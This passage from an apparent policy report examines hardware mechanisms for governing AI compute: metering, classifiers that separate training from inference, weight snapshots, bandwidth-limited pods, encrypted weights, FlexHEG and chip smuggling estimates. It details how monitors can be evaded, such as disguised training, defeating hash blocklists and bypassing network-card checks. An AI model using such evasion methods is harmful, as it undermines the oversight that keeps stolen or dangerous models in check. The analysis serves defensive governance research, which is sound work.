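The regulator also needs reports from every chip, since an owner could do undeclared work on an unlisted chip. Accurate counts from individual chips do not give a total for one model unless the records also show which chips worked on it together.

No chip on the market meets all these conditions. In April 2026 Ansari rated metering inside the chip as requiring research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The cheapest approach would adapt the fault-finding counters that chips already have. Ansari considered this the weakest option against a hostile owner, but good enough in the near term for domestic rules on cooperative cloud companies. For international agreements, Ansari favoured the sealed enclosure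 and second processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed. Nobody has published a figure for how much this would slow the chip down. A related project set out in 2024 to build a demonstrator from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but did not aim to meet the full security requirements.

A meter on the power cable would not require trust in the owner's software, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that energy is a poor measure of computation. The energy used per operation depends on the chip's voltage and on the format and values of the numbers, all of which the owner controls. They calculated that, in the worst case on A100s, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at its declared precision. Hidden work can exceed that capacity because it may use a faster number format. For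 example, if declared 16-bit work fills half the time, 8-bit work at double speed in the other half equals the machine's full declared capacity.

The worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. But a schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy still hid at least 0.41. The bound fell to 0.059 when the researchers gave the inspector much greater powers, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions. An electricity bill alone is therefore not enough to determine how much the chips computed.

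### Why a training threshold misses inference

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training also involves a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic again. This gives two standard approximations:

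training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are those a model uses for a particular token. Many large models contain specialised parts called experts and use only a few of them at a time.

Suppose a thief has 1,000 chips that each sustain 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is about 30% of an H100's top speed at 16-bit precision. In a day they perform:

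1,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

If the stolen model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the chips can process about 130 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 30,000 copies of an AI agent, each producing 50 tokens per second around the clock. Yet the chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order, and about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

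Real counts would be even lower, because memory speed often limits how fast a model can produce tokens. To generate a token, the chip must read the active weights from memory. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but generating text for a single user needs only about one operation per byte of 16-bit weights, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many requests together, so that each reading of the weights produces many tokens. If memory speed still limited the 1,000 chips to a tenth of the assumed rate, they would produce 13 billion tokens a day and take more than a century to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

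Large, legitimate services create the opposite problem. A company running 100,000 chips at the original rate would perform 10²⁶ operations every 39 days without training anything. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would not solve this, because any honest company with 1,000 busy chips would reach it in 39 days, just as the thief's 1,000 chips would.

Legislators have avoided this problem by leaving inference out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU and US thresholds and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code do not address inference. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon have better records of inference because they count the tokens in each request, mainly for billing. But these counts cover only models that the companies serve themselves, so if someone loads stolen weights onto rented machines, nobody else counts the tokens.

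### How training differs from inference

A meter that counts only training must be able to distinguish it from inference. The two leave different traces, and an observer can measure many of them without reading the weights or the data.

| Signal | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | About 6 operations per parameter | About 2 operations per active parameter |
| Memory | Weights, and the data needed to update them | Weights, and stored context for each request |
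| Traffic between servers | Large exchanges at every step | Usually much smaller |
| Power in a large cluster | Rises and falls about once a second | Varies with requests, without a steady rhythm |
| End of a step | The chip rewrites its weights | The weights stay the same |

Training can require far more network traffic than inference. When several groups of chips train copies of one model, they must combine their proposed changes to the weights at every step. For 100 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, these changes amount to 200 gigabytes. During inference, a server that runs half of a model might send about 20 kilobytes of intermediate results per token to the server running the other half, if the model represents each token with 10,000 numbers. Some ways of dividing a model need far more traffic than this, but a network card could usually measure the difference between training and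 inference.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies use such signals to check what customers had declared. It noted that a customer who orders many chips with a high-bandwidth network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. It also cited classifiers (programs that sort work into types) that had recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy. Nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against customers trying to fool them.

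### Experiments with disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari ran such tests in 2026. They recorded nine readings per second that Nvidia's standard software already provides, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models, from laptops to data centres. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

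Over five rounds, the researchers devised ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. It caught at least 99.6% of the attempts to hide training across several GPUs, even when its training data hadn't included the method used. Disguised training on a single GPU was harder to catch, and the detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against new disguises from an attacker who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

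The classifier was 98.2% accurate, but it wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, each round of checks on 100,000 chips running only inference would produce around 3,000 false alarms. A regulator could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

The readings come from software on the owner's machine, so the results hold only if the owner cannot forge the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks, including idling. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the current when the chip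 updated the model's weights. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training the classifier on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the remaining one between 48% and 88% of the time. A separate test for the dip raised that lower rate to at least 98%. The probe is harder to fool than software readings, but somebody has to install it on every monitored chip and protect it from the chip's owner.

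The newest experiment, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses a detector that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 and trained the detector only on the work that the operator had declared, which was inference and idling. The detector raises an alarm when the current looks different. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

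This method depends on an honest sample of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. He also used a model with only 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The result is promising for a single chip, but the method is far from proven for a data centre.

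Measuring a whole building's power would require much less equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in power use created as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from two meter readings per second, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result.

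However, the researchers simulated all the power data in that study and had to choose many of the settings for inference themselves. They also warned that the meter detects a regular rhythm, which other kinds of work can produce. Real measurements from a large data centre would be more informative than further improvements to the simulation.

Inference is a permitted workload in all these experiments, so a thief who declares inference and runs a stolen model has no reason to disguise the workload.

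### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely to improve models' reasoning, makes it harder to separate training from inference. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes up most of the training time.

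*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collected earlier measurements in which generating the model's attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. In the paper's own tests, generation took 49% of the time with ordinary responses and 58% with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reported 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, rising above 95% when the developers allowed longer answers. Developers generate these attempts with the same software they use to serve customers.

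Whether a project looks like training or inference can depend on whether the meter counts operations or hours. If a system generates each token once and trains on it once, generation takes about two operations per parameter and training about six, so training accounts for about three-quarters of the arithmetic. But if generation took nine-tenths of the time, a meter that counted hours would make the project look mostly like inference.

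A classifier that samples a few seconds at random would also tend to land in the generation phase of reinforcement learning. Continuous monitoring should do better, because the weights must eventually change. But some developers use separate chips for generation, and these chips never perform a backward pass. They do receive new weights after each round of training, which an ordinary service would not need, so a network monitor might check for large, regular deliveries. *CTRL* (2026) describes a system that runs generation and training on the same GPUs at the same time, which also makes the two harder to tell apart. The training recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson were of fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to such systems.

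If regulators exempt everything that looks like inference, they also exempt most of the chip time used in reinforcement learning, including any that a thief uses to improve a stolen model. Treating all generation as possible training would instead require them to monitor every chatbot.

### Shavit's snapshots

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the chip's firmware would take snapshots of the weights at random moments, because an owner who could predict the timing might briefly swap in different weights. The snapshots would go to the owner's storage. The firmware would also calculate a hash of each one, a short code that changes if the data changes, and save it where the owner could not alter it.

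An inspector would later choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask the owner for the matching weights. The owner would also have to provide a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector could then check that this process would have produced those weights, which would establish how the owner had trained the model and how much computation it took. Shavit wanted the check to keep the owner's data and weights confidential, and acknowledged that researchers still had to develop an efficient and secure way to carry it out.

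The inspector would need to examine surprisingly few chips to catch a very large run. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will save at least one in a 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8% chance of exposing the run:

0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038

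By Shavit's calculation, 60 inspections over the year would give a 90% chance of catching it.

As designed, the system would not cover inference, but Shavit noted in a footnote that firmware could also take snapshots during inference and inspectors could check them in a similar way. This would be especially useful against stolen weights, because the thief could not produce a genuine training transcript. A company using a freely downloadable model would not have a transcript either, but it could name the model and let the inspector compare the weights. If the developer of the stolen model had given inspectors hashes of its weights, the inspectors might identify the theft directly, provided the thief had not altered the weights or divided them differently among the chips.

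Inspectors would have difficulty finding a chip that the thief had used. By the same calculation, if he used 256 of the 100,000 chips for a year, they would need about 950 inspections for a 90% chance of finding one of them. If he used only the eight chips in one server, they would need about 30,000. Random inspections work well for large training runs because those runs, unlike inference, need so many chips.

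Extending the system to inference would also affect many more people. Only a few companies train the largest models, but thousands run models on rented chips, and a neocloud would have to obtain records from all of its tenants. Shavit proposed letting owners exempt some chips at first, because firmware could not reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling. The recent classifiers might help make that distinction, but thieves would still look for exempt chips.

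### RAND's fixed set

RAND's "fixed set" instead limits what chips can do together. As Ansari describes it, each chip could communicate at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips, called a pod. Links to chips outside the pod would be much slower. One version, from a Commerce Department request for comment, would restrict them to less than 1 gigabyte per second. O'Gara and colleagues, who describe a similar cap, suggest encrypting the links so an auditor could verify which chips were connected.

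The slow links would seriously hinder conventional training. Sending the 200 gigabytes of changes in the earlier example through one such link would take more than three minutes, while a step in a large run often takes about a second. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, therefore lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among possible ways to prevent unauthorised training on exported chips.

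This obstacle is becoming less effective. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange data less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, so a fixed set might still make frontier training slower and more expensive. No chip has this restriction yet, and Ansari found no published estimate of a limit that would stop frontier training without obstructing legitimate scientific computing.

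Limiting the bandwidth between pods of chips would have almost no effect on inference. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. If each pod contained eight of these chips, a thief could run a complete copy of the model in each one, and the copies would not need to communicate. Even if a model were too large for one pod and had to send 20 kilobytes per token to another, a link of 1 gigabyte per second could carry the data for 50,000 tokens every second.

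Reinforcement learning would also be hampered less than conventional training, because pods that generate attempts mainly need to send back the results and receive new weights from time to time. A regulator could make pods too small to hold large models, but this would also harm every legitimate user of those models.

### Whose model is running

An accurate meter would be unlikely to expose the front company in Malaysia, because it would show a normal amount of computation for 256 chips. A classifier would correctly label the work as inference, as the company had declared. It could not identify whose model was running, because classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's have no access to the weights. Even if each chip sustained twice the rate in the earlier example, the company would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

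Like Nvidia's telemetry, a meter could still expose a false declaration. If the front company claimed to run a small chatbot, a regulator could compare the metered computation with what its paying customers had bought. The company would struggle to explain enough computation for 20 billion tokens a day if its customers had bought only 1 billion. But many companies also use models internally, so the regulator would need more evidence before accusing the company of theft.

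Such comparisons depend on an independent meter or an honest operator. *Beyond Training* assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and 15 of them use technology that major providers already have in production. None was adequate against a state that operates the machines itself.

Physical sensors might eventually give investigators a better clue to where a stolen model is running. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a neural network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) from physical signals emitted by the hardware. If a developer knew its model had been stolen, investigators could look for machines whose signals matched that model's architecture. A match would not prove theft, because the developer's authorised copies would produce the same signals.

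## Weights that load only on approved chips, and chips that load only approved weights

None of the mechanisms described so far can identify whose model a chip is running. Two other designs restrict which weights can load on which chips. In one, a developer encrypts its weights and releases the key only to chips it has approved. In the other, a chip loads only models with a valid signature. Companies can already buy the technology for encrypted weights, but a general signature requirement for AI models is still only a proposal.

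### From an encrypted file to a running model

Developers of leading models usually keep the weights on servers they control, and customers use the model over the internet. Some customers would rather not send sensitive data to those servers. Nvidia has published a blueprint that lets a developer install its model on a customer's machines without letting the customer read the weights. The blueprint uses confidential computing, in which a processor works on data inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read.

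The process has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs the software that will run them. It sends both to the customer but leaves the key with a separate key-release service.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose memory the server's own operating system cannot read. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode.
3. The server's main processor and the GPU both go through attestation.
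4. If both pass, the key-release service sends the decryption key into the protected memory.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights there and runs the model. Questions go in and answers come out, but the readable weights stay inside.

The customer's staff can still start, stop and monitor the service, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, but they cannot read the model.

A thief who copies the encrypted file from the customer's disks cannot read the weights without the key. If the key has 256 bits, a machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Without the key, the file is useless on any chip, including old, smuggled and Chinese-made ones, whereas location checks, licences and meters work only on chips that have them.

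The key-release service has to check whether a chip is genuine and whether it belongs to a customer. A smuggled B200 running Nvidia's own firmware could pass an attestation check that covered only its hardware and software, so the developer also needs a list of the chips its customers own. Petrie and colleagues suggested such an arrangement in 2024, in which a company might encrypt a model so that only specific chips belonging to partners or customers could run it.

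If the developer stops trusting a customer, it can refuse to release the key again, but the customer may not lose access immediately. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a server that already has the key could keep running the model until someone restarts it.

### What current chips offer, and at what cost

This protection only recently became useful for the largest models, which do not fit on one chip. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several of them. But Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of its system to May 2026, and Nvidia's *Release Notes* list support for the B200, singly or in groups.

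Confidential computing slows inference only slightly if the operator sets it up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200s. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed, and a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four chips. Inference with standard software lost 30% to 40%.

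Most of that larger loss came from the way the software sent commands to the GPU. Encryption raised the time for each command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single command, the step took only 4% longer.

Training on all eight chips lost 10% to 13%, because the chips exchange more data and have to encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid did not measure work spread over several servers, which they expected to be harder to protect efficiently.

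Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result, and they did not test whether the protection was secure. Still, their tests made fair comparisons, and the cost they found for inference is low enough that it should not deter many developers.

Nvidia's blueprint shows what developers can do, but not how many of them trust it with their best models. The US government has also stopped pushing them towards it by abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required some foreign data centres to let users reach controlled models only through a "narrow, well-defined API", meaning a restricted channel for sending requests and receiving answers. Developers' main reason to protect their weights is now commercial. Because they are protecting their own property, they have a stronger motive than the owner of a chip with a location check or an expiring licence,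 who accepts the inconvenience mainly for someone else's benefit.

### Where the protection ends

Encryption protects weights only while both the readable copy and the key remain secret. A developer that trains a model in the ordinary way has readable weights on its own systems before it encrypts them. If a hacker or dishonest employee copies those weights, the developer can't undo the leak by withholding keys, because nobody needs a key to run the readable copy.

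Weights can also leak from a customer's server. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the system should stop administrators from reading the weights using their normal privileges on the machine. But the document does not cover flaws in the inference software inside the protected area, or a compromised administrator of the key-release service. It also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are signals such as timing or power use that can reveal secret data.

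The exclusion of physical attacks matters because the owner of the infrastructure has physical access to the servers, and Nvidia tells model developers that theft of the weights by this owner is their biggest risk. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access could defeat the confidential computing on current Intel and AMD processors, and undermine Nvidia's, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks.

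The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose customers if it were caught stealing from them. It is much less reassuring when the server is in a customer's own building, or in a country whose government might seize it. A developer would be unwise to rely on current confidential computing alone to protect its most dangerous model in such a place.

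Software weaknesses are also possible. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review from 2026, calls Nvidia's system a major step forward but concludes that it "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The review adds that Nvidia's proprietary components make the system hard for outsiders to analyse. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found serious flaws in SGX, an earlier Intel technology for protected processing. In April 2026 Ansari judged that protected processing on AI chips still needed research and development before governments could rely on it to verify compliance.

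These weaknesses matter more as the number of sites grows, because a thief needs only one readable copy. Suppose a developer installs an encrypted model at 100 sites, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Encryption makes each site safer, but a developer that responds by sending its model to many more sites could face a higher overall risk than if it had kept the weights in a few well-guarded buildings.

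Encryption would not stop the front company in Malaysia, which already has a readable copy of the stolen model. Confidential computing could even help it. If the company rented servers in protected mode, the same features that hide a developer's weights from a dishonest cloud company would prevent the neocloud from seeing what was running inside the virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid note that Nvidia's detailed tools for analysing a GPU's work also switch off in this mode, to avoid leaking protected data.

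### Why a list of banned models fails

If a readable copy of a model's weights leaked, the developer might ask chip manufacturers to block the model. Each chip could hash the weights before running them and refuse any model whose hash was on a blocklist.

A thief could easily defeat this list, because a hash changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. In a model with 100 billion weights, he could flip the last bit of any one of them, and no user would notice a difference in the model's answers. He might even defeat the list by accident, since rounding the weights to save memory or fine-tuning the model would also change the hash.

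The chip could instead look for weights similar to those of a banned model. This would catch small changes, but someone could rearrange the units in a layer and adjust their connections to match, which would put the weights in a very different order without changing the model's answers. A layer with 1,000 units has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Software might be able to reverse a simple rearrangement, but the chip would need to do this for every banned model each time somebody loaded new weights. Checking for similarity would also be more likely than checking for an exact match to block a permitted model.

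### What a list of permitted models would require

A chip could instead run only models with a valid signature, much as an iPhone blocks unauthorised applications. An authority would sign the hash of each permitted model. If a thief changed the weights, the signature would no longer match and the chip would not run them.

However, the chip would accept an unaltered stolen copy of an approved model, because the copy would have the same hash and the signature would still be valid. To stop a thief, the signed permission would have to specify the chips as well as the model. For example, it might allow a model to run only on the 5,000 chips that its developer and customers had registered. It could also include an expiry date, as in an offline licence.

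The table shows how such a rule would differ from encryption alone, assuming that the thief's own chips are not on the developer's list and that he cannot break their security.

| What the thief has | Can he run it on an ordinary chip? | Can he run it on a chip that requires permission for both model and chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights without the key | No | No |
| Encrypted weights and the key | Yes | No |
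| Readable weights | Yes | No |
| Readable weights that he has altered | Yes | No |

If chips loaded only approved weights, every model would need approval. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many people adapt one for their own purposes. Each adapted version has a new hash, so it would need a new signature. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would have to apply for approval, and so would a student who built a small model from scratch.

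Training would be even harder to fit into such a system, because the weights change at every step. A training run with one step per second produces 86,400 versions of the model in a day, and no authority could review them all. The authority would probably have to exempt training, and a thief could then claim to be training. Reinforcement learning would make this claim harder to disprove.

The chip would also need a way to recognise model weights, which are lists of numbers that a thief could disguise as other data, such as weather measurements. To prevent this, the chip would have to control which programs could run as well as which weights they used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one way to do this, in which users can reach the hardware only through approved software tools that do not offer forbidden operations. Developers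 would have to rewrite their code to fit these tools. Petrie and Aarne warn that adapting existing tools such as PyTorch, a popular program for building AI models, could introduce vulnerabilities, because those tools were not designed to be secure against the user.

An authority could reduce the burden by regulating only large models, which would spare users of smaller ones, such as a student and perhaps a hospital. Petrie and colleagues suggested that inference chips might require a "receipt" for any model above a certain size or amount of training computation. The receipt would confirm that the model had passed particular evaluations, and the chip would not run the model without it.

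A receipt that did not name the chips would not stop theft, though, because a thief could copy it along with the weights. The threshold would also have to be chosen carefully, because a chip could estimate a model's size from the weights in its memory but not how much computation had gone into training them. For that, it would need a trustworthy record from the chips that did the training, which existing open-weight models lack.

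A rule far less intrusive than approval of every model might require developers only to sign their own models with a registered key. A thief could still register a key and sign stolen weights. Doing so would give investigators a name and a hash to trace, though a good false identity would defeat the rule.

Any authority that decided which models could run would have great power over research and speech. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Its main safeguard is to require several major states to approve each rule. This would make it difficult for one government to ban a model for political reasons, but it would not help a small developer whose application none of the states had time to consider. Stopping thieves from running stolen models would justify this much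 control over everyone else's models only if the stolen ones were extremely dangerous.

### How FlexHEG would protect weights from the start

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is the proposal that comes closest to joining the two designs. It is the system Petrie and colleagues described, with a second processor in a sealed enclosure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, set two conditions for it. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

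The memo calls the second processor a secure processor, and later reports call it a guarantee processor. It would monitor what enters the AI chip and encrypt the data that leaves. New rules would arrive as firmware updates, which the processor would accept only if enough of the authorised parties had signed them. Its design would be public, so that governments that distrust each other could check it for backdoors.

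The enclosure would surround both processors, and one version has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting through the mesh would change its electrical properties, and the device would then erase its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

FlexHEG would encrypt weights earlier than Nvidia's blueprint does. Once training passed a set amount of computation, the secure processor could block the weights from leaving the device unless it had encrypted them for other approved chips. The developer would then have no readable copy on its ordinary disks for a hacker to steal. O'Gara and colleagues point out that encrypted links would also stop an attacker from reading the weights as they moved between chips.

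*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that FlexHEG could govern even the widespread use of leading models, an unusual strength among chip-based proposals. The argument holds only if developers train those models on FlexHEG devices from the beginning. FlexHEG would not govern weights that have already leaked or models trained elsewhere.

The same hardware could support a signature requirement, since the secure processor could check a model's receipt before letting the AI chip run it. An attacker who disabled this check on one device could run unapproved models only on that device, and would have to repeat the attack on the next. But if the weights were instead restricted to approved chips, an attacker who extracted readable weights from a single approved device could run them on any ordinary chip with enough memory.

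Petrie and colleagues wrote that making each device expensive to defeat is enough protection against some threats, but that for others it would be better to prevent even one successful extraction. An enclosure that an expert could defeat in a week could be adequate for a signature check, but not for protecting the weights of a leading model.

Current enclosures may not meet the higher standard. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still thought states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they could not estimate the cost per device.

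AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security processors these products protect, because they produce much more heat. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let air or liquid carry that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. One enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but technicians would have to open it to replace a broken chip, and an attacker who got in would reach every chip in the rack.

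One of FlexHEG's protections against government overreach could also help thieves use stolen weights. To reassure owners, Petrie and colleagues proposed that a chip could always return to a permanent, minimal set of rules, such as a limit on the number of chips that can work together. They also suggested exempting small enough groups of chips from every other rule. Since eight chips can hold a very large model, a thief with unencrypted weights and one eight-chip server might qualify for the exemption. The key-release service could still refuse to send keys to a device running the minimal rules, so encrypted weights would remain protected.

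### What FlexHEG would cost, and when it could arrive

The computing cost of encryption looks manageable. Petrie and Aarne estimated it for an H100 by comparing the work of encrypting its traffic with the chip's total capacity:

share of capacity = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ chip's operations per second

The fast links between GPUs carry up to 900 billion bytes per second, and encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so this would take roughly 3% of its computing capacity. Encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's main memory would take about 11%. These estimates are rough, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that 3% is realistic for inference, since the B200 already encrypts the links between GPUs and loses only a few percent of its speed.

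The enclosure and the secure processor would add to the device's price. Petrie and Aarne roughly guessed that buyers might accept an increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the system.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that development would cost $10 million to $100 million. Adapting existing methods to make a tamper-evident enclosure would take two to ten person-years, and designing the processor would take 10 to 40. The cost is small for the chip industry, but a research group could not deploy the finished hardware without help from chip manufacturers or data-centre operators.

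The timetable has been too optimistic so far. The August 2024 memo projected convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, a prototype measured power use, only a small part of the design. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. A year later, Ansari still rated it as needing research and development.

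Building FlexHEG into the chips themselves would take longest. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for developing leading models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started work in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Older chips would remain useful for inference after that, so a thief with readable weights could still run the weights on those chips.

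A faster option is to add the secure processor to existing servers by replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Some network cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon puts its own cards in servers with Nvidia chips. Petrie and Aarne considered the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify, and thought that an enclosure that shows signs of any tampering could be ready within one to three years.

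This version would be better at monitoring large training runs than at stopping a stolen model, because a model that fits on one server does not need the network card to run. A thief might bypass the card by loading the weights from a local drive, unless the card could also inspect the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne thought such access was possible, but Nvidia's confidential computing blocked it at the time. A chip that protected a developer's weights would therefore have to make an exception for the device checking them, and that exception would need protection from attackers.

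## Older, smuggled and Chinese-made chips

A thief with readable weights can avoid every mechanism described so far by running the model on ungoverned chips. This is easy in December 2026, because no law yet requires a mechanism and almost all AI chips lack a working one. The GPUs that report to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence are about 1% of the more than 10 million AI chips that Nvidia will have sold in 2025 and 2026, by research group Epoch AI's estimates.

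If governments required these mechanisms on new chips, they would still have to deal with chips sold earlier, chips smuggled out of their reach, and chips China makes for itself. Whether these chips are enough for someone who steals a model depends on what they want to do with it.

### What a thief needs

Suppose the stolen model has a trillion parameters and the thief stores each one in 8 bits, which is one byte. The weights then take up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum number of chips is:

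1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, or 13 whole chips

AI servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice he would use two servers. Their 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves some room for the context that the model stores for each request.

This example is only illustrative, since leading developers rarely publish their models' sizes. The same model would fit on one server if its weights were rounded to 4 bits, while a model with five trillion parameters would need at least eight servers with 8-bit weights.

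The cost of 16 H100s is modest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a smuggling case involving about 5,600 H100s with a manufacturer's price of $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, 16 chips would cost $400,000. Epoch AI says resale prices could be one and a half to two times as high, which would bring the total to $600,000 to $800,000.

Running one copy is very different from serving millions of users or directing a large team of AI agents. The table uses the earlier H100 assumptions of 100 billion active parameters and 50 tokens per second for each agent. The last column shows the case where slow memory cuts output to a tenth.

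| What the thief wants | H100s needed at the full rate | H100s needed at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| One working copy | 16 | 16 |
| 10,000 agents at once | About 330 | About 3,300 |
| 1 million agents at once | About 33,000 | About 330,000 |

The 16 chips in the first row could already run between 48 and 480 agents. A million agents might need half the computing power of xAI, a leading American developer, which had the equivalent of roughly 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

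### Estimates of smuggling into China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips directly from manufacturers and send some of them to China. Nobody knows how many fronts exist or how much each one orders, so CNAS assigned a range of plausible values to each unknown, based on reported cases where it could. It then drew values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

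CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Two later estimates cover 2024 and 2025 together. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

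| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 772,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

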